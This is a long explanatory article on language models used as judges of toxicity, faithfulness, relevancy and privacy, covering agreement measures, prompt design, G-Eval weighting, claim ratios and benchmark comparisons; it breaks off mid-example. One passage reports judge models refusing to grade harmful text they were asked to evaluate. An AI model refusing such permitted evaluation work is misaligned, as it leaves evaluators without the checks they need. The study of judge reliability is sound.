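# Using language models as judges of toxicity, faithfulness, relevancy and privacy, and why they fall short on explainability and transparency

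## What a judge metric is and what the judge sees

A judge metric is a score or label that one language model gives to the output of another by following written instructions. Much of the literature calls this technique "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Companies that run chatbots or search assistants use judge metrics to check large numbers of answers for insults, unsupported claims, off-topic content and leaked personal data. Researchers use them to compare models. The judge is the language model together with the prompt that tells it what to assess, so the same model with a different prompt counts as a different judge. The system under test is the model or application that produced the answer.

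### Why models score other models

Older automatic measures such as BLEU, designed for machine translation, and ROUGE, designed for summaries, count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. Suppose the reference answer to a shopper's question is "You're eligible for a 30 day refund at no extra cost." The reply "You're not eligible for a 30 day refund at no extra cost" contains all eleven words of the reference but is wrong. The reply "Send them back within a month and we return all your money" is roughly right, though the only word it shares with the reference is "a".

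Human readers have no trouble with this pair. But in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out that expert review is costly, hard to scale and not always consistent. They present judges as an attempt to combine the speed of automatic measures with the careful reading of experts.

How poorly word overlap matches human scores depends on the material. Studies usually report the match as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and near 0 when they have no linear relation. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, overlap measures ranked whole systems much as people did, with correlations above 0.85 on text questions, probably because so many of the right answers were names. On single answers, judges matched human scores better than the other measures did, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. In *BenGER*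 (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, BLEU correlated at 0.70 and ROUGE at 0.68 with human grades on 45 solutions, but the graders worked from the same reference solution, which makes some correlation likely for any sensible measure. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), which used statistics problems, no traditional measure came close to any of the judges.

A shop that only wants to know whether a reply contains the right order number may not need a judge. Judges are most useful for free-form replies, where a right answer can take many forms. Even there, their advantage is relative. *The illusion of a perfect metric*, a 2025 review, cites a comparison in which judges' scores correlated with people's better than older measures did, but the correlation was still only low to moderate and varied widely between methods.

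*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the approach and was the first systematic study of it. Zheng and colleagues had found collecting human votes on pairs of chatbot answers slow and expensive, so they tested whether GPT-4, then a leading model, could replace the human voters. On answers to 80 two-part questions, GPT-4 and a human expert picked the same answer 85% of the time when ties were excluded, compared with 81% for two humans. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. These figures measure agreement on general preference between chat answers. Zheng and colleagues expected that changing the prompt would extend the method, but they noted that they had largely neglected safety, and their result is not evidence that a judge can recognise toxicity or a privacy leak.

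### What the judge receives

Gu and colleagues write the process as a short formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item to assess, C is the text around it (mostly the prompt template, sometimes earlier conversation), ⊕ means joining the two, P is the language model and E is the resulting evaluation, which can be a number, a label or a sentence. C here is broader than what this field usually calls "context", which is background material such as retrieved documents. Helmer, Stein and colleagues describe the input more concretely in *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, where the judge gets the instruction given to the system under test, the system's answer, a separate instruction for the judge, and any available context.

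*Single-Turn Test Case*, a documentation page for the open-source testing tool DeepEval, gives the example of a customer asking an online shoe shop what happens if the shoes don't fit. In a typical setup, the shop's software puts the question into a longer prompt, fetches a document that seems relevant and passes everything to a language model, which writes a reply. Evaluation software then copies some of this material into the judge's prompt, and the judge generates a verdict. The table lists what the judge could receive. Its instructions are invented for illustration, and the rest follows the documentation.

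| Item | In this exchange | When the judge gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | "Do the documents support the answer? Reply yes or no and give a reason." | Always |
| User input | "What if these shoes don't fit?" | Normally |
| Answer | "We offer a 30-day full refund at no extra cost." | Always, when the check concerns an answer |
| Reference answer | A model reply promising a free 30-day refund | If someone wrote one |
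| Context: shop policy | Every customer can have a full refund within 30 days | If someone supplied it |
| Context: retrieved document | "Only shoes can be refunded." | If the software recorded it |
| Tool calls | A web search | If the software recorded them |

Small differences in this list can change the verdict. A judge with these instructions should reply yes if it is given the shop policy, but no to the same answer if it is given only the retrieved document, which mentions neither thirty days nor the cost. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked GPT-4 to grade mathematics. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer.

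The judge's instructions matter just as much. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) compared three papers that each reported a result for judges rating "fluency" on SummEval, a widely used collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. One paper used the human raters' definition but added a confusing remark about "disfluency", another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The human raters used a scale from 1 to 5, while the judges' scales included 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100.

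A judge never sees the internal computation of the system under test, meaning the numerical operations that turned the system's input into a reply, however the judge's own prompt is written. Suppose two chatbots answer the same question with the same promise of a 30-day refund, one because it processed the shop's policy and the other because the phrase was common in its training text. If the logged documents are the same, the judge receives identical input for both. If a chatbot also explains how it arrived at its reply, the judge can assess the explanation but still can't see the computation.

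The judge also cannot see the system's training data. It brings knowledge from its own training, as Helmer and colleagues note, and this can lead it to a wrong verdict. For example, a judge may accept the refund claim because thirty-day refunds are common in retail, even when nothing in the supplied documents supports it.

The judge also doesn't see steps that nobody logged. In DeepEval, the user input field should exclude the prompt template, so the judge doesn't see the shop's instructions to its chatbot, such as "never promise refunds on sale items", unless someone adds them elsewhere. If the chatbot told the customer that it had already opened a return, that statement wouldn't prove it had done so, according to the documentation. A recorded tool call would be evidence, and when a check on an action lacks that evidence, DeepEval reports an error instead of assuming a pass.

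Finally, the judge has no information about who will actually read the answer. An evaluator can describe the expected reader in the prompt, but that description is a guess. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of documentation questions for people who build judges, asks them to state the intended audience because it affects how the evaluation should work. It also cites research that found strong disagreement about the same material between annotators who were familiar with gang-related activity and those who were not. Not knowing the audience is often a problem when checking for insults or confidential details, but rarely when evaluating a refund notice.

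### Measures of how well a judge does

Evaluators test a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels from people. Suppose people read 100 of the shop's chatbot replies and find 10 violations, meaning replies the check should catch. The judge flags 12 replies, of which eight are violations and four are false alarms. It therefore misses two violations and passes 86 acceptable replies.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
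| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | Share of flagged replies that are real violations | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of real violations that the judge flags | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| False negative rate | Share of real violations that the judge misses | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Specificity | Share of acceptable replies that the judge passes | 86/90 = 0.96 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.73 |

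F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. A judge that flags all 100 replies has perfect recall, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two automatic checks for false answers, a ROUGE threshold and a judge built on GPT-4o-mini, with human labels on 200 answers to factual questions. Three people labeled each answer. Both checks had a recall of 0.957, but precision was 0.401 for ROUGE and 0.736 for the judge, giving F1 scores of 0.565 and 0.832. About three in five of the answers ROUGE flagged were false alarms. The sample was balanced on cases where the two checks disagreed, so these are not the rates one would see on ordinary answers.

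Readers can easily mix up the direction of these measures. An online guide, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, describes a test in which gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, recognised over 95% of the summaries that agreed with their source article but only 30 to 60% of those that did not. If inconsistency counts as the violation, the judge's specificity was above 0.95 and its sensitivity was 0.30 to 0.60. Someone who saw only the 95% figure would badly overrate the judge as a safety check.

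Precision also depends on how common violations are. If only 1 reply in 100 were a violation and the shop's judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, about 85% of its flags would be false alarms.

Plain percentage agreement has a related weakness. The shop's judge agrees with people on 94 of the 100 replies, which sounds excellent until one notices that a judge that never flags anything would agree on 90. Chance-corrected agreement deals with this by subtracting the agreement that luck would produce given how often each side uses each label. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, is

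kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge flags 12% of replies and the people flag 10%. By chance, they would both flag a reply 1.2% of the time (0.12 × 0.10) and both pass it 79.2% of the time (0.88 × 0.90), so chance agreement is 0.804. Observed agreement is 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or 0.69. Kappa is 0 for the judge that never flags anything. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the same guide treats values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales.

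Such a correction changes the 2023 results a little. Zheng and colleagues put agreement between two random voters at 50% without ties and 33% with ties. If those are the chance levels, 85% agreement without ties becomes 0.70, and 66% agreement with ties becomes 0.49.

### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if its score measures the property the score is named after. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. Repeating a measurement helps with random error but doesn't correct a judge that consistently measures the wrong thing.

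Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence, using pairs of texts that differed by a small edit. Some edits changed only the wording, while others, as human annotators confirmed, changed how far the claim went. With decision thresholds set to keep the judges stable, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the wording edits, as it should, so the judges would have scored very highly on a test of stability alone. But the verdict changed for only 31.9% of the edits that changed how far the claim went.

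Agreement with people does not settle validity either, because it depends on which people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used the 1,600 SummEval summaries, which three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so carelessness probably does not explain the gap, and the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the summarisation system. Narayanan does not claim that either panel is right. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little until the evaluator says who those humans were and what they were rating.

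Judges can also agree when the question they are given is badly chosen. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) corrects a mistake in Rodrigues's earlier work. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and the experimenter had given one of them a wrong destination. A judge received six true facts and one agent's message, and flagged any statement that conflicted with a fact. When the agents could read each other's messages, the measured rate of false statements rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked like an error spreading through the team.

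Rodrigues then had three other judges distinguish between messages that asserted a wrong value and messages that reported it as someone else's claim. The increase in asserted errors disappeared. Of 50 messages from the other agents, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, as a careful colleague would. Counting every mention in the new verdicts, as the old judge had, brought back most of the increase. Better models would not have helped much, because the fault was in the question put to the judge. People have not yet checked the new labels, and only ten trials used full message sharing, so the size of the effect is less certain than its cause.

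### What existing metrics cover

Helmer and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, mapped which properties the available metrics address and which software offers them. They started from a catalogue of metrics and tools for trustworthy AI kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and selected entries that apply to generated content and to systems in operation. They also searched the research literature and tool documentation, and judged relevance by citations, the popularity of code repositories and their own assessment. They kept 43 of 59 metrics: 17 from the OECD catalogue, 7 from the literature and 19 from a dedicated search on judges. Some of the OECD metrics also use judges, so the total number of judge metrics is higher than 19. They also identified 23 tools.

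They then assigned the metrics to objectives, largely following the catalogue's own categories.

| Objective | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Robustness | 28 |
| Performance | 20 |
| Safety | 14 |
| Explainability | 10 |
| Human agency and control | 9 |
| Fairness | 8 |
| Transparency | 7 |
| Privacy | 4 |

The column adds up to 100 because one metric can serve several objectives. Toxicity was the most widely implemented metric, in 9 of the 23 tools. Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), information disclosure, answer relevancy and faithfulness followed, with 6 tools each. All five metrics rely on judges. Eleven of the 43 metrics were not in any of the tools.

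Helmer and colleagues searched from 14 to 17 April 2025 and expected their results to become outdated quickly. They left out most commercial tools, whose makers publish too little about their metrics. More importantly, counting metrics doesn't measure their quality. Two entries, G-Eval and DAG, appear under all eight objectives because they are general frameworks that can score any criterion a user writes, including transparency. They make up half of the privacy entries and two of the seven for transparency. Judge metrics give transparency little coverage, which Helmer and colleagues think is probably because a judge has only its instructions and context to work with.

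## Writing the judge's instructions and computing a score

With general frameworks such as G-Eval and DAG, the quality of a score depends on the wording of the instructions, the kind of verdict the judge is told to give and the arithmetic used to turn verdicts into a number.

Most judge prompts have the same few parts. The basic prompt for harmful content in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) states the task, puts the user's question and the answer between tags to separate them from the instructions, and defines the labels "harmful" and "not_harmful". It requires a verdict and an explanation of at most 50 words, in a format that software can read. A longer version adds rules for borderline cases. For example, dodging the question does not make an answer harmful, but a well-meant warning still counts as harmful if it contains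 information that someone could misuse. Without the rule about warnings, two careful people or two judges could label the same answer differently.

### One criterion or several

An evaluator checking replies for insults, unsupported claims and leaked data can write a prompt for each criterion or put all three in one. A single prompt takes less computation, but the criteria can affect one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical chatbot conversations, each with its own checklist. Open models judged up to ten criteria at once and then each criterion alone. The largest, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts on a checklist matched in only 36% of conversations. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain the difference.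 Reordering the criteria could also change a verdict.

These figures measure only consistency, so a verdict given in isolation may still be wrong. But with separate prompts, adding a privacy check later won't change the toxicity scores. The practitioner's guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* also recommends one dimension per prompt. Judging criteria separately multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost far less, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026).

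*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that a judge given a detailed rubric may ignore anything the rubric leaves out. If the rubric lists only slurs and threats, the judge may pass a reply that mocks the customer.

### One answer or a comparison of two

A judge can score one answer on its own or pick the better of two. The guide recommends single scoring for fairly objective properties, such as policy violations, and comparison for matters of taste, such as tone. Comparison doesn't work when an answer must meet a minimum standard. If two replies both leak a customer's address, the shop should send neither, even though one may leak less.

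Comparing two answers directly picks up small differences that scoring each one separately misses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where one was better by the reference standard. When it compared those answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy.

Pairwise comparison can produce winners even when the answers hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The same model still picked winners when comparing the answers, and on many questions the winner changed from run to run. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added a distracting feature to one answer and found that open-source judges changed their preference far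 more often in comparisons than in separate scoring. The order of the two answers can also affect which one wins. For toxicity, faithfulness, relevancy and privacy, separate scoring is the natural default, and comparison is more useful for choosing between two versions of a chatbot.

### Yes or no, or a graded scale

The guide favours yes/no verdicts, partly because precision and recall can be computed directly from them. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, agreement rose with CheckEval, a method that breaks a judgement into yes/no checklist items. A graded scale records severity, which matters if the shop wants to treat a curt reply differently from a threat.

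Studies disagree about which scale is best. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve people and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Models and people agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on 0–10. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) used ten newer models and a different set of scales, and found that scores on 0–1 and 0–100 came slightly closer to human ratings than scores on 1–7 and −3 to 3. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best range varies across judges and datasets.

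There is probably no single best scale, but a careless choice can distort the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all their ratings to a 1–7 scale and found that the choice of scale alone could shift toxicity scores by up to 0.93 points. Most of the differences came from the −3 to 3 scale, probably because judges read zero as "neutral" rather than "halfway to the worst". Longer prompts that described each level reduced the effect. An evaluator should therefore say what each level means and avoid comparing averages from different scales. If the score will decide whether to block a reply, a yes/no question also has the advantage of putting the threshold in the rubric, where people can read it and debate it.

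### With or without a reference answer

With a reference answer, much of the judging becomes checking whether the response matches it. This helped GPT-4 a great deal in the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues. But someone has to write the reference, which is practical for a fixed set of test questions and impossible for unpredictable live conversations. A reference can also mislead the judge when a question has several good answers. Checks for toxicity and privacy leakage rarely need one, and a faithfulness check uses the supplied documents instead.

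### The reason before or after the verdict

The argument for asking a judge to give its reason before its verdict is that a language model usually generates text from left to right, so a reason written after the verdict can't have influenced the verdict. Biskupski and Kleber tried their basic prompt in both orders, and putting the verdict first did slightly worse on average, especially with smaller models. In a fact-checking test in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), putting the reason first raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.7% to 72.5% but lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 89.5% to 88.0%.

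*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation. Most judges became less consistent, but a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved on the harder items. Many current models reason internally before they write, so the order of the visible output probably matters less. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium settings for this internal reasoning and found no effect on accuracy. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict is still a sensible default for a judge that returns a single verdict in words, and the explanation helps people find faults in the rubric.

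### The choice of model

The judge model often matters more than any of these choices. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, compared three judges with the majority verdict of human annotators on 277 responses. GPT-5.4 matched the majority on 97.1%, GLM-5 on 94.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 87.7%.

A judge that does well on one task may not do well on another. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tested four judges and chose Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed best with people overall, while GPT-5 agreed least on every component. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried twelve combinations of prompt and scale on each of two tasks, rating sentiment and rating toxicity. Five different models ranked first at least once on sentiment, and six did on toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the toxicity set-ups and ninth in two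 others. An evaluator learns more from trying two or three candidate judges on a few hundred of their own labelled examples than from a published ranking.

### G-Eval: weighting ratings by their probability

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general method for grading text on a scale. The user describes the task and the criterion, such as rating the coherence of a news summary from 1 to 5. The model then writes its own evaluation steps: find the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a logical order, and assign a score. These steps become part of the prompt for every summary. The paper calls them a "chain of thought", although that term usually means reasoning about a particular case and these are general instructions.

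The model could now simply print a rating. Liu and colleagues saw two problems with that. Models usually give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, and one rating, such as 3 out of 5, often dominates. Many answers therefore tie. But before a model prints a rating, it computes a probability for each possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. G-Eval uses these probabilities to calculate an average:

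score = Σ p(s) × s

Here s is a rating and p(s) is its probability. Suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5. The score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. If another answer gets probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the same ratings, its score is 3.8. The most likely rating is 4 in both cases, so using that rating alone would give both answers the same score.

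The probabilities of the permitted ratings must add up to 1. If the model gives a tenth of its probability to other words, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 might receive 0.09, 0.54 and 0.27, and the weighted sum would be 3.78. Dividing by 0.9, the total probability of the ratings, corrects the score to 4.2. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes this division. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same averaging on a scale from 0 to 100, where a 60% probability of 30 and a 40% probability of 40 give a score of 34.

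On the SummEval summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier measure tested. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two raters rank items. The correlation fell only to 0.502 without the probabilities and to 0.500 without the generated steps, so most of the performance came from the model and the basic instructions. Liu and colleagues also found signs that the judge favoured text written by language models.

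Later tests gave stronger support for the weighting. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges on pairs of answers with known human preferences. The weighted average was more accurate than the single most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases, but asking for reasoning first often reduced the benefit. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time, its accuracy on one benchmark was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without. Wang and colleagues think that writing out one line of argument commits a small model to it, so the probabilities no longer reflect the model's earlier uncertainty. The advice to ask for a reason first therefore needs testing when the score comes from probabilities.

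Some model interfaces don't return the probabilities. GPT-4's didn't when Liu and colleagues ran their tests, so they asked for the rating 20 times at temperature 1 and used each rating's frequency as an estimate of its probability. Temperature controls how random the output is, and at 0 the 20 ratings would be nearly identical. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) used the same procedure. With the probabilities in the example above, the average of 20 ratings would typically differ from 4.2 by about 0.13. That is accurate enough to compare systems over many answers, but not to distinguish a score of 4.2 from one of 4.1.

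If 20 runs cost too much, an evaluator can use a model built to return probabilities. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two such "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer. They compared each with three inexpensive general models on nine sets of human-labelled material. The general models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. However, decision models write no text, so they don't explain their answers. Otherwise, the evaluator can use plain ratings and accept the ties.

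### The claim ratio

An answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and a single rating doesn't show where. To compute a claim ratio, a judge lists the separate statements in the answer and decides whether each one passes a test. The score is

claim ratio = statements that pass ÷ all statements

Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot replies, "You can return the shoes within 30 days for a full refund. We collect them from your home, and the money arrives the same day." A judge might find four statements, about the deadline, the full refund, the home collection and the same-day payment. If the shop's policy supports only the deadline and the full refund, the score is 0.5, and the list of verdicts shows which statements are unsupported.

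Helmer and colleagues trace this approach to question answer generation, a method from research on summaries. Seven of the 43 metrics in their collection use it, including faithfulness, which tests whether the supplied documents support each statement.

The score depends on how the judge splits the text. If it treated the deadline and the full refund as one statement, the chatbot's reply would score 0.33. The ratio also gives every statement the same weight, so a reply with nine correct details and one dangerous dose of medicine scores 0.9. An apology may contain no statements to check, so the software needs a rule to avoid dividing by zero. A ratio is usually the wrong summary for toxicity and privacy leakage, because one threat can make a ten-sentence reply unacceptable.

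### Decision trees

A decision tree replaces the overall rating with short questions in a fixed order. The judge answers the questions, but the evaluator decides in advance what score each path earns. For the shop, the first question might be whether the reply contains a promise that the refund policy forbids. If it does, the score is 0 and the evaluation stops. If not, the judge checks whether the reply includes the return deadline, and the score is 10 if it does and 4 if it doesn't.

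DeepEval's *DAG (Deep Acyclic Graph)* documentation describes software for building such trees. A "task" step can extract material, such as all the headings in a report, for later questions. A question can have two possible answers or several named ones. Each path either ends in a fixed score from 0 to 10, which the software divides by 10, or passes to another metric. A tree could therefore reject any reply that breaks the refund policy and use G-Eval to grade the writing in the rest.

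DeepEval recommends trees for explicit rules and G-Eval for qualities that are hard to break into rules. A tree makes it easy to see why a reply received its score. But the score isn't fully deterministic, because a language model answers each question and its answers can vary. Mistakes also add up along a path. If a judge answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets three questions in a row right only about 86% of the time. A tree with few end points also produces many identical scores.

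### A comparison of 37 models

Biskupski and Kleber collected 534 labelled items in eight categories for one of the broader tests of judge prompts on safety-related material.

| What the judge had to detect | Items |
| --- | --- |
| Encouragement of physical or mental harm | 113 |
| Promotion of illegal activity | 86 |
| Content that could damage a brand | 75 |
| Factual correctness, given a reference | 68 |
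| Personal or sensitive information | 58 |
| Malicious code or phishing text | 50 |
| Similar meaning in two short statements | 50 |
| A successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) | 34 |

Biskupski and Kleber started with 37 general models and five types of prompt. Two were basic prompts, one asking for the verdict first and the other for the explanation first. The other three added detailed criteria, and of these, one also included worked examples and another also told the judge to write its own answer and compare. They call the version with worked examples "chain of thought", although it mainly adds examples.

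Seven models were excluded because they couldn't reliably produce the required output format. A first round on smaller samples reduced the remaining 30 models to 12 and the five prompts to three, eliminating the verdict-first and write-your-own-answer versions. On the full set, GPT-4o did best with every prompt and reached the highest F1, 0.96, with the worked examples. Models with at least 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) generally benefited from the longer prompts, while most smaller ones did better with simpler instructions.

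Each of the 12 models then judged everything five times at temperature 0. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every combination of model and prompt. This measures only reliability, and only for models that had already passed the earlier rounds.

Biskupski and Kleber also tried a second-level judge, in which the same model reviewed its first verdict and could correct it. Nearly all results got worse, by only 0.01 for GPT-4o but by more for small models such as Qwen2.5 7B. Without new information, a model reviewing its own verdict seems at least as likely to overturn a correct one as a wrong one.

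Models trained specifically for judging or filtering did poorly as general judges. All five had lower average scores than Qwen2.5 7B, a small general model. Granite 3 Guardian, a safety filter, beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories of undesired content, but the two ShieldGemma filters scored close to chance.

Prometheus 2 gave the most surprising result. Its developers built it to follow rubrics supplied by the user, and Helmer and colleagues describe the Prometheus project as an effort to provide an open alternative to the GPT models that G-Eval first used. Yet Prometheus 2 beat the small general model only on personal information. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that it suffered from the yes/no format, which it hadn't seen in training, or from the lack of reference answers. Tests by Wang and colleagues also point to the format. On one benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus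 2 identified the preferred answer with 81.6% accuracy when it scored answers separately. When it had to name the better of two without reasoning, its accuracy was 33.4%, below the 50% it would have earned by declaring every pair a tie.

Some models refused to grade harmful text, particularly Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini had to be dropped from the test because content filters blocked the inputs. Refusals are a problem for a safety check because they are most likely on the harmful text it is meant to catch. Biskupski and Kleber weighted their averages by the number of usable outputs, so a refusal probably didn't count as a missed violation. A shop that uses such a judge should count refusals separately and have a person check the replies the judge refused to grade.

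The study has other limits. One person labelled all the items, so we don't know how well two people would agree. The items are in English and include no longer conversations, and some categories are very small. Positive and negative cases were roughly balanced, so precision would be lower on ordinary traffic, where violations are rarer. The best F1 was chosen from 36 combinations, so it is slightly inflated. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

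### Results with 2026 models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They gave the models 600 difficult questions, each with an AI-written answer and the verified correct answer, and asked whether the AI-written answer was right. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, average accuracy was 96.5% and the lowest was 92.7%.

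That figure is probably somewhat too high. For 553 of the 600 items, the verdict treated as correct was the one that at least 90% of the combinations gave, so a mistake that nearly all of them shared would have counted as right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff resolved the other 47 items by hand, and on those, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

The kind of mistake judges made also varied with the prompt and the model. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of errors were lenient, meaning that the judge accepted a wrong answer. With the longest prompt, the share was 52.4%, while accuracy barely changed. On items where most judges agreed, all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were lenient and none of GPT-5.5's were. For a safety check, whether errors are lenient matters more than a percentage point of accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts and cheap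 models where possible, but longer prompts did improve agreement with people on toxicity. Detailed instructions seem most useful where people disagree about the criterion.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports similarly good results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which sorted answers about obscure knowledge into three grades. The model agreed with human annotators on 90 to 93% of answers, with a kappa of 0.815 to 0.877.

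Judges do much worse on some expert tasks. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models and medical specialists compared the same answers to doctors' questions. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on which tool was best, but not on the rest of the ranking. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8.

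Rao and Callison-Burch also got mixed results. Three inexpensive general models from 2026 matched human verdicts on 70 to 80% of yes/no criteria for chemistry answers and medical chatbot replies. On graded essays by language learners, the models chose the same level as the human raters 14 to 30% of the time, while one human rater matched the others 51% of the time. The models tended to grade lower than people did. More expensive models and more reasoning changed the numbers but not the overall conclusions.

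The judges also made the same mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong, the general models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement between two judges from different companies is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and evaluators still need human labels.

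## Scoring toxicity

Toxicity covers insulting, hateful, threatening and otherwise abusive content, but people disagree about what counts as abusive. Friends on a gaming forum may swear at one another in ways that a shop would never accept from its chatbot. An evaluator therefore needs a written policy defining toxicity before choosing a judge model. Without one, the judge applies whatever standard it learned in training.

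### Writing the policy

DeepEval's *Toxicity* page sets out a policy with five categories: personal attacks, mockery, hate, dismissive statements, and threats or intimidation. It gives a toxic and an acceptable example of each. "You're clueless and have no idea what you're talking about" counts as a personal attack, but polite disagreement doesn't. The definition on the *Toxicity* page of Arize, another evaluation tool, covers hateful statements, insults, abusive language directed at a person, and threats. It doesn't mention sarcasm or dismissiveness, so a sarcastic reply that fails under DeepEval's policy might pass under Arize's, even if both judges apply their definitions correctly.

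The shoe shop from the earlier examples would need something more specific. This policy is invented for illustration.

| Case | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Insults and mockery | Flag any remark that belittles the customer, including sarcasm |
| Hate | Flag remarks that demean people for their ethnicity, religion, disability, sex or similar characteristics |
| Threats | Flag any threat, including a threat to close an account because of a complaint |
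| Bluntness | Pass a plain refusal such as "We can't refund shoes you have worn outdoors" |
| Swearing | Flag it when it is aimed at a person |
| Quoted abuse | Pass abuse that the reply only reports or condemns, and flag it if the reply agrees with it |

DeepEval generally leaves quoted statements out of the score because they aren't the system's own opinions. Suppose a customer complains that a courier called her a stupid cow, and the chatbot answers, "I'm sorry our courier called you a stupid cow." A judge without a rule for quotations could flag the apology, much as the judge in Rodrigues's experiment counted reported errors as asserted ones.

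A judge can also miss a toxic reply. If a customer sends a hateful message and the chatbot replies "Couldn't agree more", the reply contains no abusive words. DeepEval's standard calculation extracts opinions from the reply alone, and Arize's evaluator reads a single piece of text, so both may miss the toxicity. To catch it, the judge also needs the customer's message.

### One verdict or a ratio

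DeepEval's standard method is a claim ratio based on the opinions in a reply. In older documentation from Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, the score was the share of opinions that were toxic, and the pass threshold was a maximum. In the current version, the score is the share that are not toxic and the threshold is a minimum, so a high score now means a safer reply.

Suppose a long reply contains 20 opinions and one of them includes a slur.

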